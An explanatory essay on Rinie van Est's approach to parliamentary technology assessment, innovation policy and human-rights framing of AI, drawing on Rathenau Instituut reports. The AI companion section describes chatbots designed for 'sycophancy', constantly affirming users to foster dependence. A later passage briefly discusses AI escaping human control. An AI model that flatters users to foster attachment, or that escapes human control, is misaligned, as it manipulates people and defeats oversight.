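# Rinie van Est on technology assessment and the governance of AI

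## What is parliamentary technology assessment, and how does Van Est practise it?

Technology assessment (TA) studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions about it. Parliamentary TA does this for a parliament and for the public debate around it. Rinie van Est, a Dutch physicist and political scientist born in 1964, has practised it since 1997 at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, a public research body whose main audience is the Dutch parliament. His academic writing about parliamentary TA therefore describes work he does himself. He studied applied physics in Eindhoven and political science in Amsterdam, and his doctoral thesis, *Winds of Change* (1999), examined how politics, innovation and economics interacted in the wind energy of California and Denmark. He now works on subjects including AI, immersive technology, synthetic cells and the burial of radioactive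 waste. Since 2019 he has also held the chair of Technology Assessment and Governance at Eindhoven University of Technology, an unpaid professorship that the Rathenau Instituut funds.

### From Washington to The Hague

Technology assessment (TA) emerged in the United States in the 1960s, and Congress got its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. In *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes*, Van Est, Nentwich and colleagues (2016) explain the office as a response to the executive's greater power over technological change, which led Congress to want "unbiased" information of its own. Several European countries followed in the 1980s, each adapting the relationship between parliament and TA body to its own political culture. In Denmark and the Netherlands, controversies over technology seemed to have also opened a gap between politicians and the public, so the TA bodies there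 made public education and debate central to their work and ran early experiments in "participatory" TA.

The Dutch Rathenau Instituut is named after the physicist Gerhart Rathenau, who, according to the institute, wanted citizens as well as parliament to discuss the social consequences of new technology such as microelectronics. The government founded it in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, and it took Rathenau's name in 1994. About 60 people work there, according to the institute's *Who we are*.

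The Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), includes an example of the institute's ordinary work. The digital affairs committee of the Dutch House of Representatives asked it to investigate whether recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see on social media, could help someone sway an election. After the October 2025 election, the researchers sent parliament their first findings. They wrote that outsiders without internal data from Facebook, Instagram or TikTok can hardly establish whether coordinated interference took place, but that members could ask the platforms to publish their own post-election evaluations.

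European practitioners agreed in 2004 on a definition that fits such work. It describes TA as a scientific, interactive and communicative process that helps to form public and political opinion on the social aspects of science and technology. By this definition, an assessment can succeed without reaching a verdict on the technology.

Van Est and his co-authors add that a TA body depends on its relations with parliament, government, science and civil society. They asked European organisations to express in percentages how far each of the four took part in their work, and found five of fifteen conceivable combinations in use. They advise anyone founding such a body to acknowledge the dependence of TA in order to achieve independent advice that has an impact. Clients, funders, board members and reviewers all shape what an assessor can do, so a founder should arrange those ties deliberately.

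### The promotion side and the control side

Van Est classifies types of TA by their audience. He distinguishes the promotion side, which develops, funds and advances technology, from the control side, which includes parliaments, regulators, users and citizens. In his account, modern states kept the two sides separate. Government and industry promoted innovation, and regulators dealt with the harmful "side effects" afterwards.

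Parliamentary TA serves the control side. Van Est calls it a mild critique of the old division of labour between promoting technology and controlling it, because it helps parliament and the public do their part better but keeps that division in place. Constructive TA works on the promotion side, bringing social concerns to developers to influence how a technology is designed. He regards this as the radical critique, because it makes both sides answerable for both the harm and the hoped-for benefit. For software that ranks job applicants, a constructive assessor would talk to the engineers while they can still change what the software measures. A parliamentary assessor would tell members of parliament which groups stand to lose and whether existing law protects those groups.

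Van Est wants parliamentary TA to go beyond its usual role by asking what innovation policy is for and helping to bring about effects that a democracy has chosen. This connects to his wider dispute with innovation-first thinking. He also thinks academics who practise constructive TA inside research programmes can learn from parliamentary assessors, who have learned by trial and error while working amid open political conflict.

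### Policy making as powering and puzzling

Van Est gives his fullest theory of the work in *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically* (2019), written against the background of "post-truth" politics and the rise of radical right populism. He starts from the idea that democratic policy making consists of structuring problems, because people have to work out what the problem is, and for whom, before they can choose a remedy. They do this through four processes. "Powering" is the contest over who gets their way, and "scientific puzzling" is the effort to establish the facts. Participation involves citizens, and deliberation is the exchange of reasons among them.

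He assigns each of these four processes a regulative ideal, a standard that nobody meets in full but that can still guide conduct. The ideals are, in order, political equality, truth, citizen participation and ideal communication. For instance, an honest contest for power treats citizens as equals, and honest puzzling aims at truth even when the answer is inconvenient.

The founding of the OTA shows what parliamentary TA can bring to powering, since it gave a legislature knowledge that did not depend on the executive. For puzzling, Van Est and his 2016 co-authors describe a case where this contribution was missing. In 2012 the Bulgarian parliament set up a temporary committee on shale gas, which held three hearings with outside experts and invited both scientists and campaigning organisations. Critics still doubted its objectivity. It seems that nobody had integrated, interpreted and reviewed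 what the witnesses told the committee, which is the work a TA body does. Van Est treats participation and deliberation as a pair, "participation-cum-deliberation". Citizens who are brought together do not necessarily exchange reasons, so an assessor has to design the conversation as well as recruit the people.

Countries differ in how much TA their politicians will tolerate, and Van Est distinguishes seven levels of political support. The level depends on whether members of parliament do the assessing themselves or leave it to experts, and on how far they let TA take part in the puzzling, organise public participation, or both. An attitude to the democratic ideals underlies the level of support, and it can be affirmative, indifferent or adverse. An affirmative politician lets the ideals guide the use of a process, an indifferent one ignores them, and an adverse one uses the same process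 to undermine them. Commissioning an expert study to learn something would be affirmative, while commissioning one to manufacture doubt would be adverse.

Van Est concludes that parliamentary TA of any kind is very unlikely to find support where indifference or hostility prevails. The problem is circular, because TA is supposed to strengthen democratic policy making but needs politicians who already care about democratic ideals. He sees a partial way out in populism itself, because some populists demand that ordinary people be heard, which is a democratic demand. A TA body that organises participation can meet that demand while opposing hostility to science and democracy.

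### The four parts of an assessment

In *Technology Assessment for sustainable development*, a 2025 talk for UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, Van Est laid out what an assessment should contain. His slides contrast "sociotechnical reality" with the "technological dream", his name for the belief that technological progress automatically leads to social progress. They divide the work of assessment into four parts.

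The first part covers how the technology develops, including uncertainty, the role of expectations, and the whole system a device needs in order to work. His example is green hydrogen in the Netherlands, which is stagnating because of problems outside the chemistry: uncertain demand, higher costs, scarce sustainable energy and a delayed national hydrogen network. The second part covers social, legal, ethical and ecological aspects. The third asks what the technology contributes to sustainability, which Van Est describes as a transition from an unsustainable sociotechnical system to a sustainable one, with experiments to build up the new system and "exit policies" to wind down the old. The fourth is governance, a society's capacity to make collective choices and carry them out, which involves several levels of government, firms, supervisors and critical citizens.

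AI companions, chatbots that present themselves as a friend, therapist or lover, can illustrate the scheme. The example is not an assessment by Van Est, though much of its material comes from the Rathenau Instituut's report on dialogues with citizens, *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?", 2026).

The assessor would begin with what the makers promise and what the product depends on. The makers of apps such as Replika promise company. The apps depend on intimate data about the user and on design choices that encourage attachment, including "sycophancy", the habit of constantly affirming whatever the user says. The system under study therefore includes the language model, the business model and the people who want company. For the second part, several concerns came up in the dialogues: dependence, losing the ability to handle contradiction, weak protection of personal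 data, and whether something that only simulates feeling can be a friend. An assessor would add the electricity that the data centres consume.

The third part fits companion chatbots less easily, because Van Est's scheme developed around energy as much as around AI. It is hard to name an unsustainable system that the chatbots would help to replace. If we stretch sustainability to include a society's capacity for care, the useful question is whether chatbots relieve loneliness or make it more bearable to leave people alone. An experiment might then be a therapy bot under professional supervision for a limited period, a condition that participants in the dialogues proposed. An exit policy might phase out designs that profit from dependence.

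The institute recommends tightening the law and its enforcement, limiting the commercial exploitation of intimate relationships, supporting citizens, and tackling the loneliness that makes a digital companion attractive. Only some of these measures concern the technology itself, and tackling loneliness would fall outside a risk assessment of the chatbot alone.

### Looking ahead, and the question of who speaks for whom

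All four parts concern things that have not fully happened yet, and Van Est deals with this in several ways. One is to look for issues before they reach the political agenda. He points out that environmental damage, now a textbook risk, went unrecognised for a long time, and that it took great scientific and political effort to get climate change accepted as a problem. An assessor who worked only from the agenda would have missed both. Researchers at the Rathenau Instituut use the term *waardenlacunes* ("value gaps") for values that a new technology may threaten but that nobody in politics is discussing yet.

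Another approach is to treat expectations as evidence about the people who hold them. Forecasts attract money and shape policy whether or not they come true, so an assessor asks who expects what, and what would have to be in place for the forecast to hold. The hydrogen case is an example.

Anticipatory governance is a fair description of this practice. It means preparing debate, institutions and rules for a technology before its effects have settled. Van Est does not use the term in the UNCTAD slides or in his most recent essay, where he speaks of technology assessment and of governance. The Rathenau Instituut's policy paper *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* comes close to the term, with a chapter on anticipating new technology.

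The method also involves the public early, which raises the problem of representation. Van Est sees this as the most sensitive political problem of participatory TA. At that stage the technology has no users or obvious victims, and few people have a formed opinion about it. He has observed that experts must move "upstream" along with citizens, because experts know no more than anyone else about what an unfinished technology will mean in daily life.

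The institute's current dialogues on the digital future are a large attempt at this. The Ministry of the Interior requested and funds the programme, which runs from February 2024 to February 2027 according to *Multi-year dialogue programme on the digital society*, an entry in the project list of EPTA, the European network of parliamentary TA bodies. Willemine Willems leads it, so it illustrates the institute's practice more than Van Est's own work. Its three themes are social relationships, democracy and the living environment, and each theme has sessions in four of the twelve Dutch provinces.

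For the first theme, the Rathenau Instituut held two one-day citizens' panels, in Groningen in November 2024 and in Rotterdam in February 2025. Each had 48 participants at six tables. Participants first named what they valued in friendship, love or family, then walked through a small exhibition of existing, emerging and invented technologies. Afterwards they returned to their list of values to see whether anything had changed, and discussed which futures they wanted and who should do what to get there. The order matters because a conversation that starts with a technology tends to stay focused on what the technology can do.

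Fourteen shorter sessions involved people who seldom join such a panel, including school pupils and people with a mild intellectual disability. The institute says about 130 people took part, although its own map lists 133 pupils at three secondary schools alone. In a Rotterdam community centre, the team met a group of women with a migration background, whom an online consultation would not have reached. The team had translated its value cards into Turkish, but language remained a barrier. One bilingual participant told the researchers that digitalisation made life far too complicated for these women, some of whom could not read.

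Participants welcomed technology that connects people. They accepted machines as practice partners or therapists under certain conditions, but reacted to digital friends and lovers with discomfort and indignation. They found it hard to describe a future they wanted and mostly came up with ones they feared, often feeling that nobody could prevent them. Willems drew a similar interim conclusion in *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst*, telling van Trigt (2026) that there was much unease and resistance.

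The researchers say that they report the range of views and not how many people held each. This is an honest way to handle the problem of representation, since a few hundred people can raise a concern that officials had overlooked even though they cannot represent the whole country. A minister therefore could not conclude from these sessions that the Dutch reject AI companions.

Pierre Delvenne and Céline Parotte, political scientists at the University of Liège, are less hopeful about participatory TA. In *Technology assessment and democratic theories* they list problems it has had from the start: its impact is hard to measure, participants are hard to recruit and disproportionately from elites, costs are high, and politicians ignore the results without explaining why. Most parliamentary TA offices have replaced the ambitious formats with quicker and cheaper ones. The Dutch programme goes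 against that trend. Its visits to schools and community centres at least partly address the recruitment problem, but no organiser can stop politicians from ignoring the results without explanation.

### Whose values?

Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) raise a deeper objection in *Making the invisible visible*. They argue that TA judges technologies good or bad for society while its practitioners present themselves as neutral. They find hidden values in both TA's purpose and the running of each exercise. The purpose rests on the conviction that a more pluralistic process yields better outcomes. In each exercise, organisers decide whom to invite and what to discuss. They commonly ask citizens about values without asking them to challenge how experts selected the facts. In workshops with organised interests, discussion of start-ups and regulation can displace the question of whether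 the technology is desirable.

Delvenne and Parotte had already argued that neutrality does not even protect TA institutes from closure. In *Breaking the myth of neutrality* (2018) they recount how the OTA took pains to serve both American parties, and how the Republicans closed it anyway after winning both chambers of Congress, some of them citing a lack of neutrality. The Flemish parliament abolished its TA institute after thirteen years of well-regarded work, with only the greens opposed. Delvenne and Parotte advise institutes to declare their politics and look for allies. The history supports their criticism of neutrality better than their advice, because it doesn't show whether an institute with declared politics would have lasted as long.

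Van Est accepts much of the charge. He argues in the 2019 article that parliamentary TA is political by nature, and that doing it well requires acknowledging the political character, strengths and weaknesses of both science and participation. He goes further in *Op herontdekkingstocht* ("On a journey of rediscovery"), an essay with Eefje Cuppen, the institute's director. They write that the institute's mandate itself contains a normative position (Cuppen and van Est, 2026). In their view, because science and technology affect society deeply, a democratic process is needed in which different voices are heard early, including those that usually go unheard.

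This deals directly with the first kind of hidden value and does less about the second. Cuppen and Van Est describe continual reflection on whom the institute works with, whom it involves and which words it uses, but most of it happens among staff and board members. Lucivero and her co-authors want participants to be able to question the rules of the exercise while taking part in it.

### When democracy itself is in dispute

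The essay is also Van Est's most recent statement on science and politics, and its tone is darker than in 2019. He and Cuppen distinguish resistance to science, some of which is healthy in a democracy, from the undermining of science. They see undermining in Viktor Orbán's expulsion of the Central European University from Budapest and in the second Trump administration's cuts to research on climate and on the ethics of AI. They do not predict the same for the Netherlands, but note that 45 Dutch university employees needed one-off security measures in 2023 and another 14 needed permanent ones.

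To consider how a public research body should act under such pressure, Cuppen and Van Est borrow four roles from the American political scientist Roger Pielke. The "pure scientist" summarises knowledge without regard to policy, and the "science arbiter" answers factual questions from policymakers. The "issue advocate" narrows the options by arguing for a particular course, while the "honest broker" widens them by combining research with perspectives from society. The Rathenau Instituut acts as an arbiter when it reports what the country spends on research, and mostly as a broker when it reports on dialogues. Cuppen and Van Est sympathise with scholars who change role under pressure, such as the economist Reyer Gerlagh, a former member of the UN climate panel, who joined a road blockade in a white lab coat because he thought politicians had ignored climate science for decades. The institute's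 own "compass" consists of scientific quality, relevance to policy and society, and an explicit commitment to democracy. Because its work must be relevant, they say, it may not avoid controversial subjects such as climate and big tech.

Cuppen and Van Est also use the compass to determine when the institute should stop. If the Netherlands became an illiberal democracy that ignored or abused research, they argue, the institute would no longer be able or willing to do its work, and staying true to its role would mean giving it up. Others in the field share their commitment but draw a different conclusion. Armin Grunwald, who heads the TA office at the German parliament, holds that TA must become an issue advocate for democracy once democracy comes under pressure, and Delvenne and Parotte ask what strategies of avoidance or resistance an office might use. Cuppen and Van Est are clear about when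 the institute should stop, but say less about what it should do as conditions worsen before that point.

Cuppen and van Est place the Netherlands in that stretch today. The Dutch broadly support democracy but disagree about what it is. Some think an elected majority should have its way even when its decisions challenge the rule of law, while others would protect the rule of law even against the majority. An institute that takes democracy as its norm will eventually have to say which of these it means. For now, Cuppen and van Est have made the question a theme for discussion in the institute's fortieth anniversary year.

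## Why does he reject both innovation-first and narrowly risk-focused thinking?

Van Est's commitment to democracy puts him at odds with two common ways of thinking about technology, because both leave a democracy little to decide about what a technology is for. People who put innovation first expect social progress to follow from technological progress, while those who think narrowly about risk ask only whether a technology will cause measurable harm.

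### The technological dream

Van Est argues against innovation-first thinking most fully in *The search for a good digital life*, an essay from around 2020 for KVAB, the Flemish academy of science and the arts, which had invited him as one of three "Thinkers-in-Residence" on digital innovation. The essay describes the technological dream as a comfortable division of roles. Scientists and entrepreneurs are heroes who need not answer for the risks of what they make, and governments may stimulate innovation without any particular aim and leave the "side effects" to later politicians. Nobody in this arrangement has the job of dealing with the harm, which Van Est calls organised irresponsibility, a term he borrows from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck.

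The internet is his main example. He argues that digital innovation was a free-for-all for two decades and that whistleblowers did much to end it. Edward Snowden exposed American mass surveillance in 2013, and Christopher Wylie later revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to try to influence American voters. Mark Zuckerberg then admitted to Congress that Facebook "didn't take a broad enough view of our responsibility". Van Est also contrasts the cheers for Steve Jobs at the 2007 iPhone launch with the abuse Queen Beatrix received on social media after her 2009 Christmas speech, in which she worried about people hiding behind their screens. This contrast is weaker evidence, since people who attend a product launch are already enthusiastic. The scandals support his argument better, because the public learned of both practices from insiders.

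Van Est considers the lag of law and ethics behind technology a political choice, though people often describe it as unavoidable. He reasons that a digital transition requires new devices, business models, language for public debate, moral frameworks and laws at the same time. All of these take attention and money, so a government that pays for the devices and neglects the rest is in effect choosing to let law and ethics fall behind.

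One of his examples is the virtual reality headset, which combines a computer, a camera and biometric sensors on a person's body. This makes it possible to influence wearers in real time without their noticing. The Rathenau Instituut asked whether the law should treat the headsets as biomedical technology, but politicians showed little interest. It is fair to call this a choice, since politicians had been warned, but that charge is harder to defend when nobody has seen the problem yet. Van Est had conceded in 2017 that societies struggle to set goals for innovation in time, because it took huge political fights to get even inequality and environmental damage onto the agenda.

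Laurens Dassen, a Dutch member of parliament, has since made a similar complaint in stronger terms. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a policy memorandum on AI, he writes that the technology is developing orders of magnitude faster than democratic control, legislation and institutions. He blames a lack of urgency in parliament, which he says treats AI as just another promising innovation. If he is right about the speed, more money for ethics and lawmaking would narrow the gap without closing it, and a government would still have to choose whether to slow the technology down.

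### Three framings of innovation policy

In a 2017 article, Van Est placed this belief in progress within the history of innovation policy. He took the outline from the innovation scholars Johan Schot and Edward Steinmueller, who distinguish three framings: research for growth, innovation for competitiveness, and innovation for social transformation. The framings differ in who is responsible for harm and in the role of TA.

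After the Second World War, the consensus became that research should serve economic growth. Governments paid for basic science and trusted that discoveries would reach the market and benefit society. They regarded technology development as a value-free process that needed protection, so regulators did not steer it and dealt only with the harm it caused. American TA emerged within this framing, as part of the effort to control that harm.

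In the 1980s, globalisation led governments to pursue innovation for competitiveness. They had noticed that knowledge does not reach the market by itself, so they also promoted entrepreneurship and the uptake of new technology. Responsibility for harm stayed with regulators. Schot and Steinmueller describe foresight, regulation and TA in this framing as add-ons to the core activity of promoting innovation. Van Est still credits this framing with making room for parliamentary TA in Europe and for the ethical and social research that governments attach to large technology programmes.

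Innovation for social transformation directs policy towards goals such as better health or sustainable energy, and it starts from the premise that innovation can do more harm than good. Developers now share responsibility for the social effects of their work. Politicians must fit laws and institutions to the goals they have chosen, as well as limit the damage. Van Est traces much of this thinking to constructive TA. He suggests that parliamentary TA could contribute by assessing whether existing governance helps or hinders the chosen goals.

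In 2017 he thought that support for the transformative framing was fragile and that growth and competitiveness still dominated European policy. He also warned that a transformation need not be aimed at social benefit, or at any goal, and gave the digital revolution as a prime example.

The Rathenau Instituut reports in *Sturen op innovatie* (2026), a message to parliament, that geopolitics has led the Dutch government to steer innovation in a more targeted and selective way. The institute says this makes the policy explicitly political and normative, and asks parliament to weigh the values and interests involved. The change supports Van Est's view that innovation policy involves political choices, though the government's reasons are partly different from his. It may still make choices he would not like, because a state can also steer towards military strength or market share.

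### Society as the starting point

Policymakers commonly start from a technology and ask how to embed it in society. Van Est would have them start from the society people want and treat technology and the economy as means to it. He works this out for three goals of innovation policy:

| Policy goal | Usual aim of innovation | What can go wrong | Van Est's broader aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Technological superiority | Strategic short-sightedness | Arms development together with arms control |
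| Economic prosperity | Developing and using key technologies | Organised irresponsibility | Developing technology, economy, debate and regulation at the same time |
| Social welfare | Tackling social challenges | Projects driven by technology, which may soon be obsolete | Value-driven digitalisation, with people and public values at the centre |

Van Est uses drones as his security example. Military engineers try to stay ahead of the enemy, but technical superiority offers only limited protection against cheap technology. Islamic State began dropping bombs from commercial drones in Syria in 2017, and in early 2019 a single drone user caused Heathrow airport to close temporarily. Van Est quotes a developer of autonomous drones who said that how people use the technology "is essentially their business", and he takes this as a refusal to accept responsibility. Belgium's federal parliament ruled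 in 2018 that the country must never use "killer robots", which Van Est describes as the world's first preventive ban of this kind. He praises the moral signal but points out that Belgium still permits research into automatic weapons, so it remains part of the arms race.

For social welfare he turns to value-driven innovation, the Rathenau Instituut's term for developing technology and social arrangements together, starting from public values. The scheme seems to come from *Valuable digitalization* by Van Est, de Bakker and colleagues (2019), a report on how local government can innovate in the public interest. It has five processes:

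- **Assessing public values:** making clear which values and objectives people want to pursue.
- **Experimenting:** making room to try new things.
- **Seizing opportunities:** staying open to what digital technology offers.
- **Mitigating risks:** protecting citizens from harm as far as possible.
- **Working and learning together:** involving governments, companies, researchers and citizens.

Van Est finds a working example in the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which coordinates Belgium's electronic services in that field. Frank Robben, who helped to set it up, told a stakeholder meeting that such projects succeed when the organisers bring the main parties together and get them to agree on principles and goals, some of which are already in law. The parties then decide what is and isn't desirable, look for a balance, and build the result into the design of the system. At the Crossroads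 Bank nobody wanted to outsource identification to a company like Apple, so the partner organisations manage it themselves and accept the drawback of having no app.

But Robben was describing his own work, and Van Est offers no independent evidence of how well the system serves the public. Robben also advised keeping out "the battalion of lawyers who come to defend interests". This may help the parties agree, but people who stand to lose from a new system sometimes need a lawyer to be heard. Van Est acknowledges that some stakeholders do not want to take part and that others are hard to reach, such as children without an internet connection at home when schools go digital.

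### The Flemish plan for AI

Van Est tests the Flemish government's approach to AI against this ideal. In May 2019 Andries Gryffroy, a Flemish nationalist member of parliament, said, "I am an engineer. I believe in technology." He then asked the innovation minister, Philippe Muyters, a party colleague, what the government should do to stimulate AI and respond to its challenges. Muyters thought government should invest in research, encourage and facilitate the use of AI, and raise awareness and train people. The government also set up a Knowledge Centre for Data and Society to advise it and encourage discussion of ethics.

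Van Est grants that the government's approach goes beyond the technological dream, because it recognises that society has to prepare for AI. But he objects to the role it gives society, in which informing the public, training workers and dealing with ethics all serve to clear the way for technology and business. In its 2019 AI policy plan, the government calls concerns about ethics and law legitimate, but complains that discussions of them "frequently get stranded" on possible negative consequences and overlook what AI could do for social problems. Van Est detects a fear that criticism will hold up progress, and wonders whether ethics has become an appendix that makes innovation politically acceptable. In Schot and Steinmueller's terms, the plan looks like innovation for competitiveness with ethics added on.

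He answers Gryffroy with his own motto: "I am a citizen. I believe in technology and society." In practice, this would mean starting from a social problem and asking what part, if any, AI should play in solving it. Van Est and fourteen colleagues give an example from health care in the Rathenau Instituut's 2026 policy paper for the new Dutch cabinet. AI can help care workers finish their paperwork faster, but it doesn't change the system that makes them record and justify every action. They warn against *innovatiesimplisme* ("innovation simplism") and remind the cabinet that, besides promoting innovation for the economy, it has three other public tasks in this area: promoting innovation for social challenges, embedding innovation in society, and regulating the opportunities and risks.

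Van Est's reading of Flanders rests mainly on a parliamentary exchange, a policy plan and three debates with stakeholders, and he says a proper answer would require far more research. These sources are better evidence of how officials talked about AI than of what they did. He also thinks Flanders already practises value-driven innovation in its electronic government and smart-city projects, so he is asking it to extend that approach.

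### Hard and soft impacts

Van Est also thinks it is too narrow for government to concentrate on preventing harm, although critics have accused his own field of the same focus. In 2017 Harro van Lente, Tsjalling Swierstra and Pierre-Benoît Joly argued that TA attends almost exclusively to "hard" impacts. They call an impact hard if people can quantify it, few dispute that it is harmful, and a clear causal chain connects it to a technology and an identifiable agent. Illness caused by a factory's emissions can meet all three conditions. Effects on friendship, identity or the good life usually do not, and policymakers tend to treat these "soft" impacts as private matters.

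The critics suspected that TA assessors avoided moral ambiguity (uncertainty about which values apply or what those values require) because policymakers deal badly with it. Assessors could weigh health risks against efficiency in a report, because everyone recognises both as public concerns, but they would find it harder to address what real friendship is.

Van Est agreed that TA should pay attention to such matters but denied that it had ignored them. He replied that ethics had been part of the Rathenau Instituut's work since the mid-1990s and that its 2014 book *Intimate Technology* dealt with the economic and political struggle over people's intimacy and attention. He thought the real obstacles to a debate about the good life were a persistent belief in technological progress and people's difficulty in recognising the unintended effects of innovation.

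He also hesitated to use the word "soft", arguing that in politics it may mean only that an issue has not reached the agenda yet, as was once true of environmental risks. This argument works well for climate change, which scientists can measure, but less well for friendship. Political effort will not produce an agreed measure of friendship, and part of the critics' point was that officials distrust what they cannot measure. The institute's recent citizens' dialogues on social relationships are a better answer to the critics than his argument about the word "soft".

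Even a hard impact can have causes that a narrow analysis misses. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Van Est says the programmers designed the software to detect pedestrians only at crossings, and she was about 100 metres from one. He discusses her death as a matter of human dignity, because the company paid too little attention to how people behave. But a competent safety engineer would also have asked how people cross roads, so the case supports better risk analysis as much as it supports looking beyond risk.

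Van Est keeps risk analysis, since mitigating risks is one of his five processes, but he objects to making it the whole of policy. A product can pass every safety test and still change society in ways that nobody chose.

### Can Europe afford its values?

ALLEA, the federation of European academies, raised an economic objection in 2019. Van Est quotes its argument that Europe is losing its technological advantage, which may lower living standards and weaken "the political power that protects these standards". ALLEA wondered whether Europe was placing human dignity too far above economic growth. The objection has force because it appeals to the values themselves, which a poor and dependent Europe might be unable to defend.

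Van Est calls ALLEA's question a good one "in principle". He accepts that ecological, social and ethical considerations can limit technology and the economy. Maurits Vande Reyde, a Flemish liberal politician, feared that Europe would lose out to China and America on 5G, and Van Est agrees with him that governments should stimulate innovation to keep a country competitive. But he wants people to weigh these values at the start, so that their choice guides the innovation. He warns that ALLEA's question could also frighten people back into the technological dream.

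A government can use this to decide when to weigh growth against dignity, but not how much of one to give up for the other. His best examples do not help much, because the Crossroads Bank has no foreign competitors, while a European company that develops language models could lose customers to a less scrupulous foreign rival.

Recent conflicts over digital dependence have made the two concerns harder to separate. The Rathenau Instituut's 2026 paper describes how the International Criminal Court felt compelled to change suppliers after the United States threatened to cut off its access to Microsoft. This partly supports ALLEA, since Europe may be unable to protect its institutions without its own technology. It also gives Europe a reason besides growth to develop that technology, which is to keep a say in how its digital society works.

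### Risk tiers and catastrophic risk

Van Est seems to have published nothing as sole author about the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act, or about catastrophic risk and loss of control over advanced AI. Any comparison therefore has to be extrapolated from his other work and should not be taken as his own position.

The AI Act sorts systems into four categories, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and sets stricter rules for riskier ones. Some of its critics share Van Est's concerns. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the Act departs from rights-based laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and so protects human rights less effectively. Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, propose social disruptiveness as a complement to the Act's approach.

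Van Est and his co-authors at the Rathenau Instituut are willing to work with the Act's risk tiers. They cite signs that generative AI weakens pupils' critical thinking as a reason why the Act is right to class education as high-risk, and they worry about proposals to weaken the law. A loss of critical thinking is close to a soft impact, so the tiers can evidently cover more than physical harm. They also see gaps in how the Act covers the analysis of data from devices that read brain activity. They say it applies only to very specific uses, has many exceptions, and relies on developers to assess themselves.

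Catastrophic risk is a harder test. In 2023 the US-based Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. A law aimed at that danger might require outside testing of the most capable models and let the government block training it considers too risky.

Public values give little guidance on the technical questions raised by such a law, such as which test would reveal that a model is escaping control, or what result should stop its training. Van Est's five processes also depend on learning from experience. Antwerp can try a smart-city project and abandon it if it fails, but a society that lost control of a powerful AI system might not get a second chance. His list of public values includes control over technology, which covers understanding a system, predicting it and knowing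 who is responsible for it, but the scheme has no rule for when control should take priority over the other values.

Some of his other ideas apply better. His demand that arms control keep pace with arms development resembles the call for a pause, whose supporters wanted time for safeguards to catch up. His doubts about the word "soft" are also relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. Few people would dispute that this would be harmful, but nobody can quantify the probability with confidence, and the responsibility might be spread over many companies and governments. The risk therefore fails two of the three conditions for a hard impact, but by Van Est's reasoning that is no reason to keep it off the political agenda. A law against catastrophic risk would mainly concern whether a model is safe to build and use. On Van Est's principles, parliament should also debate what the model is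 for and who would benefit from it.

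## Why does he make human rights and public values the frame for AI?

To debate what an AI system is for, a parliament needs a standard to judge it by. Van Est takes his standard from human rights and public values. His reasoning starts with how close technology has come to people's bodies and relationships. He calls technology intimate when it is within us (a cochlear implant) or close to us (a fitness tracker), comes between us (social media), gathers data about us, or behaves like us (a chatbot).

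These kinds of intimacy support one another. People let devices into their homes and pockets, the devices record what people do, and engineers use the records to build machines that imitate people. In *Human rights in the robot age* (2017), Van Est and the lawyer Joost Gerritsen give the example of Google, which trained its translation software partly on the work of human translators at the European Parliament.

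The records also become part of a feedback loop. A device measures a person, software turns the measurements into a profile, and someone uses the profile to intervene in what the person does. The device then measures the result, and the cycle repeats. *Urgent Upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017), a Rathenau Instituut report that Van Est co-wrote, describes a smart home that records the temperature, works out what the occupants like and adjusts the thermostat. Few people would object, because the occupants want to be warm.

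The loop is more troubling when the company running it and the user want different things. Slot machine makers use short cycles of stimulus and response to draw gamblers into what players call the "machine zone", where they play only to keep playing. Van Est and Gerritsen argue that app designers apply the same psychology, because an app earns more the longer people use it. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which Facebook and Cornell University academics altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users, without their informed consent, to influence their emotions.

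### From biomedicine to the smartphone

A doctor could not have run that experiment so freely. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has had a treaty on biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, since 1997. It protects private life, autonomy and informed consent when people apply biology and medicine to human beings. Article 2 puts the interests and welfare of the human being above "the sole interest of society or science". The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, had called for the treaty's preparation in 1991.

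Van Est and Gerritsen want similar protection for digital technology. Lawmakers have concentrated on technology that works inside the body, but technology outside it now also affects people's physical, mental and social lives. A surgeon needs a person's consent to implant an electrode in their brain, but a company that tests ways of changing people's behaviour through their phones often does not ask. If the law is meant to protect the person, it is arbitrary to limit that protection to technology inside the body. Van Est and Gerritsen also compare technology firms with Dutch psychologists, whose code of ethics requires respect for clients' rights and provides a complaints procedure. They see no reason why people should have less protection when a technology firm experiments on them.

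The analogy with medicine is weak on consent. A patient usually deals with one doctor, who can ask for consent before treatment, but someone in a house full of connected devices deals with many companies at once. Van Est and Gerritsen themselves expect informed consent to come under growing pressure as the devices multiply. The Oviedo Convention's order of priority transfers better than its consent procedure. Van Est and Gerritsen value Article 2 because it puts the individual's interests first unless strict conditions justify an exception.

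### Six applications and seven groups of rights

PACE commissioned the study to prepare a report by Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member. Between July 2016 and April 2017, Van Est and Gerritsen examined six applications: self-driving cars, care robots, electronic lifestyle coaches, AI that sorts people into categories, AI in the courts, and virtual and augmented reality. They asked how these might strengthen or harm seven groups of existing rights:

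- respect for private and family life, including data protection
- human dignity
- peaceful enjoyment of possessions
- safety and liability for damage
- freedom of expression
- freedom from discrimination
- access to justice and a fair trial

The authors worked mainly from legal documents and published research, and they say that they don't cover every technology or human rights issue. They left out technology inside the body because others had studied it widely. Their work identifies legal questions but doesn't measure how often rights are violated. The categories are also uneven. Human dignity does not appear by name in the European Convention on Human Rights, though the European Court of Human Rights has held that respect for it belongs to the convention's "very essence". Liability for damage falls mostly under ordinary private law.

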